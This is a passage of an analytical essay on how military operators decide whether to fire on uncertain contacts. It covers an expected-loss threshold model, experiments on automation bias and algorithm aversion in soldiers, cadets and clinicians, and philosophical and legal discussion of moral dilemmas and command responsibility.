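An operator watching a contact on a screen can make two mistakes, hitting an innocent contact or sparing an attacker. Let p be the chance that the contact is hostile, E the loss from hitting an innocent one and M the loss from sparing an attacker. Firing is a mistake only if the contact is innocent, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × E. The expected loss from holding fire is p × M. Firing therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than E/(E + M).

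As an illustration, suppose each mistake carries a penalty of 1. The threshold is then 0.5, and the operator should fire only if the contact is more likely hostile than not. If the operator expects so much blame for letting an attacker through that M rises to 9, the threshold falls to 0.1.

Now suppose a machine raises an alert for 95% of hostile contacts and, by mistake, for 5% of innocent ones. If 1 contact in 100 is hostile, then 10,000 contacts include 100 hostile ones, which trigger 95 alerts, and 9,900 innocent ones, which trigger 495. Only 95 of the 590 alerts are real, so p after an alert is about 0.16. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 holds fire, but would shoot if the penalty alone lowered that threshold to 0.1. An operator who fired on every alert would hit more than five innocent contacts for each hostile one.

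M can be high because holding fire would do real harm, not only because the operator would be blamed. If an attacker would kill nine times as many people as a mistaken shot, an M of 9 reflects that harm, and a low threshold for firing is easier to defend. The law of war sets no numerical threshold, so the model describes incentives and cannot show whether a shot is lawful. Problems arise when the consequences for the operator differ from the harm to other people. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require an army to attack all of them. If the target is a junior militant at home, waiting until tomorrow may do little harm, and most of the operator's M may come from superiors who want more strikes.

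Blame can push the other way too. If a wrongful shot also costs the operator 9, the threshold returns to 0.5.

A penalty for delay, D, applies whenever the operator holds fire, even if the contact turns out to be innocent. The expected loss from holding fire becomes p × M + D, and the threshold becomes (E − D)/(E + M). With E and M both at 1, a D of 0.7 lowers the threshold to 0.15, which is just low enough for the operator to fire after the alert.

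So far the operator has had no chance to check the first alert. Suppose the operator can run a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently of it. If it also indicates a hostile contact, p rises to about 0.78, and if it does not, p falls to 0.01. Either result makes the decision much easier. But an attacker may strike before the test is finished, and then the operator incurs the penalty M. The table shows the expected penalty for each choice after the first alert, with E set to 1.

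| Choice after the alert | M = 1 | M = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0.16 | 1.45 |
| Fire at once | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Check, with no risk that an attack comes first | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Check, with an 80% risk that an attack would come first | 0.17 | 1.22 |

The 80% is the chance that a hostile contact strikes before the check is complete. With M at 1, checking is better than holding fire if this chance is below about 73%. With M at 9, checking is better than firing at once if it is below about 53%. So even an operator who dreads letting an attacker through should usually check when there is time. This dread is most harmful when the decision window is too short for a check. A penalty for delay can be harmful even in a long window, because checking takes time and so incurs the penalty.

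These gains depend on the second test being independent. If the same interference causes the same error in two radars, as may have happened to the Patriot batteries in April 2003, their agreement adds little evidence.

### Soldiers and cadets who resisted the machine

The model assumes that the operator gives an alert the weight it deserves. Operators may instead give it too much weight (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). The largest recent experiment with military personnel found algorithm aversion.

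For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of an AI targeting-support system. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). As Shereshevsky describes the results, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail about the information behind a recommendation.

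This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to computers, but weaker evidence that they check the advice properly. The experiments compared two sources of advice, so an officer who approved 90% of an analyst's proposals and 80% of a machine's would count as averse to machine advice while still approving most of it. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security also wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Shereshevsky himself calls the research a single study with clear limitations.

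American cadets were also hard to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

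In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to test the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all AI-advised rounds, including those with good advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was bad, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to them.

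The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4% of the time, close to the public's 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 44.4% figure probably overstates aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 AI-advised rounds. The cadets' percentages are based on 516, which suggests that they cover nearly every such round.

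It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the public, and they had scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with the public's 52%. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for both differences. The researchers suspect that military education explains the gap but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They also could not use this design to test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as reportedly happened with Maven before the Minab strike.

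The public sample came from an earlier and much larger study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short briefing on a new targeting tool might therefore make an operator trust it more than no briefing would, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

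None of this contradicts the Israeli officers who said they had approved names in seconds. The officers said superiors had told them to accept the software's list, whereas nobody in either experiment had a superior demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports of such hurried approvals, but they also note that an army can instruct its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Errors would then follow even if no individual had a bias toward machines.

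### People with little else to go on

In other experiments, people deferred heavily to machines. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated drone strikes with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants that its opinions were random.

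When the robot disagreed, the laboratory participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. The laboratory group's accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Reversal rates were similar for decisions about whether to kill.

Participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, so haste does not explain this. But the image no longer contained the answer, and they had only a shaky memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. Those who gave way had been less confident at the start. In the laboratory, they rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 among those who stood firm. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Following it was not wholly unreasonable, since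 a person who is barely guessing has little to lose by listening to an adviser who might know more. But those who followed the robot were wrong to assume that it knew more than they did.

In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labels objects on a screen. The labels had no significant effect in fairly simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes. A companion article from the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people may sometimes ignore such data.

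An officer approving a coordinate and a score is more like Holbrook's participants. He has not seen the target himself, and the software may be the only source he can consult in time.

However, even experts who can see the evidence for themselves sometimes follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

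In the cadets' experiment, ten of the machine's suggestions were good and ten were wrong, and nobody built up the machine's reputation first. This may have affected the results a good deal. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A targeting system that had been right for weeks might therefore have misled the same cadets more often.

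### Less time to look, less time to think

Time limits can increase reliance on a machine. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 American online participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial-recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

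The face-matching system's help improved participants' accuracy at every speed, and most when they had seen the faces only briefly. But even with help they did worse than the system would have done alone, because they also overruled it when it was right. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy at every speed. An earlier version of the experiment showed the same pattern, but the results were not statistically significant, perhaps because the faces were too easy to match.

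It made sense for participants to rely more on the machine under time pressure, because two seconds of viewing gave them weaker evidence of their own while the machine was as accurate as before. Their greater reliance was therefore not necessarily a bias. The danger is that an operator in a hurry is less likely to notice when the machine has failed.

A medical experiment found a smaller effect among specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. The researchers measured how far each expert moved toward the AI estimate, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. Experts with more clinical experience relied on the advice less.

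Some evidence suggests that time pressure can also make people less likely to accept a machine's advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes earlier research in which people made a decision, then received AI advice, and were more likely to accept it when they had more time. The paper suggests that time pressure causes people to anchor on whatever came first, whether that was their own decision or the machine's recommendation.

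The two sets of findings are compatible if the effect of a time limit depends on which step it shortens. Hua and colleagues limited the time for looking at the faces, which left participants unsure of their first answers. Limiting the time for thinking about advice could have the opposite effect and lead people to keep their first answers.

Targeting software usually presents its proposal before the officer has formed a view, but the cadets, Holbrook's participants and Hua's participants all gave their own answers first. These experiments may therefore understate how strongly a hurried officer would follow the software. Asking officers to judge the raw evidence before they see a score might help, but it would take up some of the time they have to decide.

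### Penalties for mistakes

In the model, an equal penalty for both mistakes should not move the threshold, because E and M rise together. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, came close to testing this with 79 male American soldiers. In a virtual-reality scene, figures in camouflage walked toward each soldier, who had to shoot enemies and let friends pass. Some figures were hard to identify because they wore a blend of the enemy and friendly camouflage patterns. In one session, a belt gave the soldier an electric shock whenever he shot a friend or spared an enemy. In the other, the belt only vibrated.

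The threat of a shock did not significantly change how inclined the soldiers were to shoot, which fits the model. Under the threat, they made their correct decisions to shoot while the figure was slightly farther away, and their confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. Unclear camouflage had a much larger effect. The soldiers shot 27% to 29% of friendly figures when the pattern was unclear, compared with 11% or 12% when it was clear. Doubt made them more willing to shoot, although the penalties for the two mistakes were the same.

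The shocks may have been too mild for the experiment to reveal much. Each soldier had chosen the highest level he would tolerate, and the researchers used the level below it. The threat of shocks did not raise the soldiers' reported anxiety. Earlier studies had found that this threat made people shoot more readily and hit more friendly targets, but in at least one of them the control condition had no feedback at all, which makes the results hard to compare.

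People can take longer to decide when the stakes are higher without deciding better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer, yet they tended to defer more to an AI system when it was wrong, although this difference was not statistically clear. This tendency contrasts with the Israeli finding that soldiers grew warier of the machine when a strike endangered more civilians.

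None of these experiments isolated the effect of a penalty for delay (D). Cantelon and colleagues gave soldiers a shock for sparing an enemy, which corresponds to M, but a soldier who took longer and then answered correctly received no shock. To measure D, researchers would have to show two groups the same contacts with the same machine advice and penalise slow answers in only one group. Without such a study, the claim that fear of blame for delay makes operators fire on weaker evidence rests on the model, testimony and a few incidents with many other possible causes.

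The penalty could also be much milder than a court-martial. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that command climate and evaluation criteria decide whether a military treats judgement as an obligation or as friction to minimise. If a unit rates its officers by the number of targets they approve, every check lowers their rating slightly, even if nobody threatens them. The article also warns that fast AI-supported work can narrow the options before a commander realises there is a choice. An officer might then check the proposed target carefully without learning of a better one.

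### Orders and advice

Some of the pressure on an operator comes from people. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. Lying in a brain scanner, each participant heard orders to give, or not to give, an electric shock to another person, whose hand they could see on a live video. The experimenter had told them that they were free to disobey. The cadets disobeyed less often than the civilians. (The other person was working with the researchers and received a shock too weak to hurt.)

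Each shock earned the participant five cents. Civilians kept the money, but military rules required the cadets to give theirs to a cause of their choice, which may have made the shocks easier to justify. Still, the cadets faced no punishment for refusing and could see the hand they were hurting, while an operator approving a strike usually has more to fear from refusing and sees less of the person who would suffer.

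The same research group studies the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions, by asking people to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. People tend to judge the interval to be shorter when they act by choice than when they act under orders. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, junior cadets gave long estimates even when they chose freely, which suggests a generally weaker sense of agency. Tricoche and colleagues found a weaker sense of agency in cadets than in civilians when both disobeyed, but also cite two earlier studies that found no difference between the groups.

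Giving orders can have a similar effect. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. Sense of agency fell both in agents who shocked the victim under orders and in commanders who gave the orders. If this carries over to a targeting cell, an order to strike could leave nobody fully feeling that they caused the strike. But the study measured agency indirectly, through time estimates in milliseconds, and a weaker sense of agency does not by itself make someone approve a bad target.

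Machines can influence moral choices as well as identifications. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American military cadets each worked for three months with a robot or human assistant. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers toward that option. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

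The robot and the human had almost the same influence: 49% of cadets shifted after the robot's advice and 48% after the human's. Evidently, the cadets did not discount the robot's advice despite their familiarity with it. The rapid reversals suggest that the most recent advice caused much of the change, although some cadets may have genuinely reconsidered. An officer whose software always stresses military advantage would get only one side of the argument.

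### Stalling when every option looks bad

Operators can also fail by not deciding. *Avoidant authority* describes "least-worst" decisions, in which every option seems likely to cause harm and the person must choose the least harmful. The psychologists Neil Shortland and Laurence Alison have studied how soldiers make such choices, partly by interviewing them about the hardest decisions of their careers. Some people respond with decision inertia, which means they go over the same options again and again without committing to one. *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention* calls this redundant deliberation.

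In the model, waiting is worthwhile only if it could bring evidence that moves p across the threshold. An operator who asks for a newer image is seeking such evidence, while one who spends the same minute picturing a dead family and then a dead crew loses time without changing p. A superior may not see the difference, and a penalty for delay would apply to both.

*Police Perfection* distinguishes maximisers, who look for the best possible option, from satisficers, who settle for one that is good enough. Maximisers are more likely to procrastinate and to dwell on what might have happened. They are poorly suited to least-worst choices because no amount of searching will find a good option.

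Blame may encourage stalling as well as haste. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people condemn harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. For an operator who expects to be judged this way, E is larger than M, so holding fire feels safer. A duty to defend a ship or a city can reverse this, because failing to act then becomes the offence. Which error a unit makes more often may therefore depend on which one its commanders punish.

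An operator who is struggling to decide can end the delay by accepting a machine's recommendation, which could be one reason uncertain people accept such advice so readily. But researchers on decision inertia have relied mostly on interviews and imagined scenarios, so their work does not show how often air-defence console crews freeze.

### From the laboratory to combat

Military and civilian participants made similar choices in one experiment but not in another. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, cadets and civilians flew simulated drones and had to decide whether to redirect a danger toward one person to save five. Most people in each group did so, and the researchers found very few significant differences between the groups. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* reports an experiment in which participants played a commander deciding whether to admit civilians fleeing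 shellfire into a camp. About half of the civilian participants refused, compared with some 80% of the military ones. The military participants tended to justify their choice by the wider aims of the deployment, which a civilian might not consider.

Student and online samples are reasonable evidence of basic habits, such as relying on advice when unsure, but are less reliable for estimating how often soldiers will do so. Cadets are more like actual operators, but most are in their early twenties and have never approved a strike. The medical studies suggest that experienced operators would rely on a machine somewhat less than beginners but would still follow some of its mistakes.

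The tasks differ from combat as much as the people do. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, a study relevant to police shootings, notes that its participants were never in danger and had to choose explicitly between "shoot" and "don't shoot". In the field, an officer often holds fire simply by continuing to watch, and can change his mind until the time to act runs out. An experiment that demands an answer after seven seconds turns this continuous decision into a single choice, and may miss the point at which a real operator would have asked for help.

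Laboratory machines also make mistakes far more often than any army would knowingly accept. Holbrook's robot gave random opinions, and the mammogram software was wrong in 12 of 40 later cases. Researchers need many errors to get results from a short session, but frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious. A session of ten or twelve trials can't reproduce the experience of a Patriot operator, who could watch a screen for weeks before the first false alarm that mattered.

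## Whether the bind is a true moral dilemma, and who is to blame

Operators in the bind may choose badly because of fear, haste or misleading advice, but it may also be that every choice open to them is wrong. Philosophers call this a true moral dilemma. *Moral Dilemmas*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as a situation in which a person has two duties and can fulfil either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Many hard choices don't meet this definition. In an example from Plato, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. He has a duty to return it, but his duty to protect people from harm is clearly stronger, and he can return the weapon once the friend recovers.

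In an invented case, an air-defence operator is guarding a barracks where 30 soldiers are asleep. Her software labels an approaching track as an attack drone, but at 50 metres a second it could also be a light aircraft with four people aboard. Her orders are to engage attacking drones, and she has 60 seconds to fire before it is too late to protect the barracks. A call to the civilian control tower would identify the track, but it would take 90 seconds. Calls have gone through headquarters since her commander closed the direct line a month ago to save staff.

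The operator can fire in time or complete the check, but not both. Her duty to defend the barracks comes with her job, while her duty not to kill civilians is one everyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither kind of duty always takes priority over the other.

### The law as a way out

A lawyer could argue that the operator never has two conflicting duties. Article 57 requires only feasible checks, and a 90-second check is not feasible in 60 seconds, so she has no duty to complete it. If the evidence she can gather in a minute suggests that the track is civilian, firing would be unlawful, and she would have no duty to obey an order to fire.

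Thomas Aquinas dealt with an apparent dilemma in much the same way in the thirteenth century. Mann's *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, a review of M. V. Dougherty's book of that name, describes a priest who must drink the wine left in the chalice at mass but finds that someone has poisoned it. He seems to sin whether he leaves the wine or drinks it, since drinking it would be either suicide or a demand for a miracle. Aquinas answered that the rule omits a critical circumstance, and that a priest who leaves poisoned wine does not sin. A duty to verify every target similarly looks absolute if the words "so far as feasible" are left out.

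The operator should therefore forget the tower and spend the minute on checks she can finish in that time, such as looking at the track's height and calling the pilot on the distress frequency. She can also look for a third option, such as sounding the alarm at once so that some of the soldiers reach shelter and waiting becomes less dangerous. Similarly, medieval writers who thought lying was always wrong held that a man hiding a fugitive from his enemies could refuse to say anything. Cholbi (2016) argues that people should deliberate on the assumption that there are no true dilemmas, and one advantage of doing so is that they keep looking for such options.

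The legal argument is weaker if the minute ends and she is still unsure. She is excused for not making a check that was not feasible, but that does not make an unverified track a lawful target. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers this rule, so there is no clear legal answer for an operator who is 60% sure.

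Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, says operators in this position are in a "moral gray zone". Montgomery, a Navy commander, had stood watch on the bridge of an aircraft carrier in the Strait of Hormuz while Iranian speedboats approached threateningly. She argues that in places that are neither at peace nor fully at war, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants may conflict with the right of self-defence. In her fictional opening scene, the crew of an American destroyer has followed peacetime practice and set the Aegis system to require an operator's permission to fire, so supersonic missiles hit the ship within seconds of the alarm.

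A right alone cannot create a dilemma, because nobody has to use it. But American rules of engagement also oblige commanders to defend their units, so commanders in Montgomery's gray zone do have two duties. She adds that the armed forces expect crews to trust human judgement in peacetime and the machine in war, which leaves crews between peace and war without a settled habit.

### Uncertainty about the facts

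The operator would have no conflict if she knew what the track was. She ought to fire at a drone and ought not to fire at a light aircraft, and the track cannot be both. So she may have only one duty and not know which it is. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes people who cannot find out what is right, and so may end up doing wrong, from people whose every option is wrong.

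This describes most real cases well. Once the facts were known, nobody argued that the *Vincennes* should have shot down an airliner or that the United States should have hit the school in Minab. It also explains why a faster check helps so much, since no amount of information would resolve a real conflict between two duties.

Mann recounts that medieval commentators on church law thought the people who had Christ put to death were in difficulty because of their own ignorance. These people sincerely believed they were punishing a blasphemer, but the commentators blamed them for not consulting the apostles and the scriptures. The operator's ignorance is easier to excuse, because she cannot find out what she needs to know in 60 seconds.

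However, the duty to verify exists because attackers do not know everything. Montgomery retells the case of H. M. Denny, a lieutenant in Afghanistan in 2008. After a bomb hit his platoon's patrol, a helicopter crew saw four men nearby and asked permission to fire. Denny had twelve questions that he could not answer in time. He approved the strike without the authority to do so, and the dead men turned out to be insurgents.

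If only the facts matter, Denny did what he ought to have done. Montgomery thinks he was lucky, and warns against calling the decision right because it turned out well. Montgomery seems correct, because an officer who is right four times out of five on this sort of evidence has an 89% chance of hitting at least one wrong group in ten such strikes.

The argument from uncertainty still holds if an operator's duty depends on the evidence she has rather than on facts she cannot know. She should then choose the option with the lower expected loss. Suppose a hit would kill all four people in the aircraft or all 30 in the barracks, and that all deaths count equally. She should fire if the chance that the track is a drone is above 4/34, or about 12%. This rule would allow her to shoot at a track that was probably a civilian aircraft.

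Few people would accept this, because killing someone seems worse than failing to save someone. Fabre, in *Internecine War Killings*, separates a person's right not to be killed from the right to receive life-saving help. If killing a civilian counts ten times as heavily as failing to save a soldier, the threshold rises to 40/70, or about 57%. But the right weight is hard to determine, and the soldiers also have a special claim on the operator, whose job is to protect them. The operator may therefore be unsure about both the track and which duty is stronger, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, not knowing which duty prevails does not show that neither does.

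### Regret after the best choice

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus both thought that true dilemmas exist. Williams contrasted conflicts of duty with conflicts of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, rational people must regard a conflict between beliefs as something they can in principle eliminate, but they need not regard an ethical conflict this way. If the operator learns that the track was an aircraft, she drops her belief that it was a drone, but she cannot so easily drop what she owed to the people aboard, even if firing was the best choice she had.

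One of Williams's examples was Agamemnon, the commander in Aeschylus's play who sacrifices his daughter for the expedition to Troy. Marcus wrote about a doctor who can save only one of two patients who need him equally. As Greenspan (1983) explains, Marcus meant that the doctor ought to save each patient and will fail one, not that he is unsure which to save.

Opponents object that true dilemmas lead to a contradiction. Let D stand for firing within 60 seconds and V for completing the check before any shot. The argument has four steps:

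1. The operator ought to do D, and she ought to do V.
2. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, so she ought to do D and V together.
3. "Ought" implies "can", so she can do D and V together.
4. But the check takes 90 seconds, so she cannot.

Williams rejected the second step. He held that she has two duties but no third duty to do both. Other philosophers reject the third step. A different argument is harder to escape. Completing the check first means not firing within 60 seconds. If people also have a duty to do whatever fulfilling their duties makes unavoidable, she has a duty not to fire in time as well as a duty to fire in time, so the same act is both required and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas usually reply that a duty to do something does not create a duty to do everything it makes unavoidable.

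Marcus also argued that rules can be consistent even if they sometimes conflict, as long as people could obey all of them in some possible world. The operator's rules are consistent in this sense, because a faster telephone line would let her follow both. This doesn't help her during the minute, but it suggests what to change. In a 1980 article, Marcus concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often.

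The main evidence for true dilemmas is the guilt people feel whichever way they choose. If guilt is appropriate only after doing wrong, and appropriate after either choice, then both choices were wrong. Critics reply that the right feeling may be regret, which does not require wrongdoing. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain, but has done nothing wrong. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams must add a step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that another reason has defeated. MacIntosh (2015) notes that some soldiers feel suicidal guilt even over killings that were morally justified, so guilt alone is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

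The argument from guilt has a further weakness in the operator's case, as the possible outcomes show.

| | The track is a drone | The track is a light aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| She fires in time | Nobody dies | Four civilians die |
| She completes the check first | Up to 30 soldiers die | Nobody dies |

Whatever the track is, one of the operator's options harms nobody. By contrast, in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will die. If the operator fires and the track turns out to be a drone, she owes no grieving family an apology. She may regret taking the risk, and perhaps exposing people to a grave risk is wrong in itself, but this is a weaker reason for guilt than Sophie's.

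The argument works better when officers know who is likely to die. In the strike on Ibrahim Biari, for example, Israeli officers reportedly expected to kill many civilians in order to protect soldiers.

### Dilemmas that come from earlier wrongs

Aquinas accepted that some dilemmas are real, but held that they arise only for people who have already done something wrong. The twentieth-century philosopher Alan Donagan took a similar view. A man who knowingly makes two incompatible promises will have to break one, but this reveals no flaw in morality, since he should not have made both.

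Donagan holds that the earlier fault must be the person's own. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* may fit this account, if he created much of his own time pressure by pursuing the gunboats. The invented operator does not, because she did not close the telephone line. Someone else imposed the conflict on her, so Donagan would have to say that one of her duties gives way.

Her commander is much more like the man with two promises. He owes his soldiers a defence and civilians a proper check, and he has made it impossible for his unit to provide both in time. So on Donagan's theory, the case does involve a self-made conflict, but it is the commander's rather than hers.

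Some writers extend the idea to other people's wrongs. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the theologian Kate Jackson-Meyer argues that unjust social structures can create tragic dilemmas, in which even the best available action may involve taking part in wrongdoing. This account fits the operator's situation better than Donagan's does, although the commander's staffing decision may have been a mistake rather than an injustice.

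Knowing who caused the conflict between orders and the laws of war does not tell the operator what to do. The philosopher Thomas Hill argues that morality has to guide people from where they are, however they got there. The operator still has to decide within the minute, using the evidence and checks she has time for. But how the conflict arose matters a great deal in deciding who should answer for the result.

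### A superior who chooses the window

If the aircraft turns out to be civilian, the commander may say that there was no time to check. That is true of the operator, who had 60 seconds, but the commander had a month in which he could have kept the direct line open or moved a radar to detect the track earlier. At 50 metres a second, detecting the aircraft 1.5 kilometres farther away would have given the operator the missing 30 seconds.

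The duty to verify also binds the people who plan attacks. The operator at the console could not make the check, but someone with more authority could have made it earlier. If superiors could excuse a missed check by citing a lack of time they had caused, an army could escape the duty by never leaving time for it. The treaty has no express rule about such shortages, so this argument rests on the treaty's purpose, and a court might allow commanders more latitude.

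A commander may still have had a good reason for reassigning the people who used to answer the direct line, such as an urgent need to defend another base. The time a crew has also depends partly on the enemy, and no staffing plan can change the speed of a supersonic missile. The plea is reasonable if he considered the effect on checks and had no better way to use his staff, but much weaker if he never thought about it.

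The plea is weakest when the deadline has nothing to do with the enemy, for example when a headquarters allows 60 seconds to approve a strike on a house that will still be there tomorrow. The planners at Minab also worked to a deadline their own side had set.

Ignorance of the problem may not excuse a superior either. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) argues that the duty to take constant care implicitly requires commanders to understand how their autonomous weapons work. Superiors should also train operators to recognise malfunctions and to switch the system off. A commander who knows the system this well should also know how long his crew needs to check a target.

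### The moral crumple zone

If the operator fires and kills four civilians, investigators will probably identify her before they find the order that closed the telephone line. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light misled the operators about whether a valve had closed.

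The Iranian case and the threats against two officers of the USS *Spruance* over the Minab strike fit her idea fairly well. In the Iranian case, the commander of a single launcher received by far the longest sentence, although Canada's investigators thought his superiors had probably had hours to notice the misalignment.

Sometimes blame falls on nobody rather than on the nearest person. Montgomery points out that nobody was held individually accountable for the deaths in the American cases, the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns. Either way, the people who designed the procedure or set the pace are not held accountable.

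People can also blame the machine. Montgomery cites an experiment in which participants blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. Spadaro mentions a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. This tendency could help a commander who wants to avoid questions, because courts cannot punish software.

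### The limits of command responsibility

Under the international law doctrine of command or superior responsibility, superiors are criminally responsible if they had effective control over the offenders, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers have suggested treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate, so that its commander would answer for what it does. Spadaro rejects this because the doctrine concerns control over people, and a commander cannot discipline a weapon or send it for trial.

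The doctrine also requires the subordinate to have committed a complete crime, including the mental element. For most war crimes, the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge, which its appeals judges have interpreted as virtual certainty about the consequences. The operator honestly believed she was firing at a drone, so she probably committed no war crime. In that case, her commander is not responsible under this doctrine, even if he caused her mistake.

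Some scholars think a superior can be liable for failing to prevent a subordinate's crime even if the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro argues that this reasoning does not apply when an operator never formed the required intent, because there is then no complete crime to prevent.

A second incident would put the commander in a worse position, because he and the operator would have had notice of the danger since the first malfunction or mistake. After that first incident, he may have to withdraw the system until someone fixes it. But the operator's intent would still matter. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that lawyers dispute whether recklessness about the effects of an attack is enough for a war crime.

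A commander who sets an impossible deadline may also have broken the duty to take precautions without committing an international crime. Spadaro notes, as do Bo and colleagues, that international law does not make a breach of this duty a crime in itself. The state can still be responsible for the breach, and the UN mission's finding that the United States failed to verify the target at Minab was partly a finding of state responsibility. Establishing state responsibility doesn't require proving what one person knew, but the commander may face no consequences.

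Bo and colleagues add that investigators may struggle to establish who broke which rule because so many people develop and use these weapons. Digital logs could help. In the invented case, a log would show when the operator saw the track and which displays she opened, but probably not why her commander had closed the line, for which investigators would need his staffing records.

National law is more direct, because a military can charge a superior with neglecting his own duties. The Navy disciplined the captain of the *Stark* over his ship's readiness without having to prove that any subordinate had committed a war crime. A similar charge could cover a commander who negligently left his crew without a usable check.

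### Threats as an excuse

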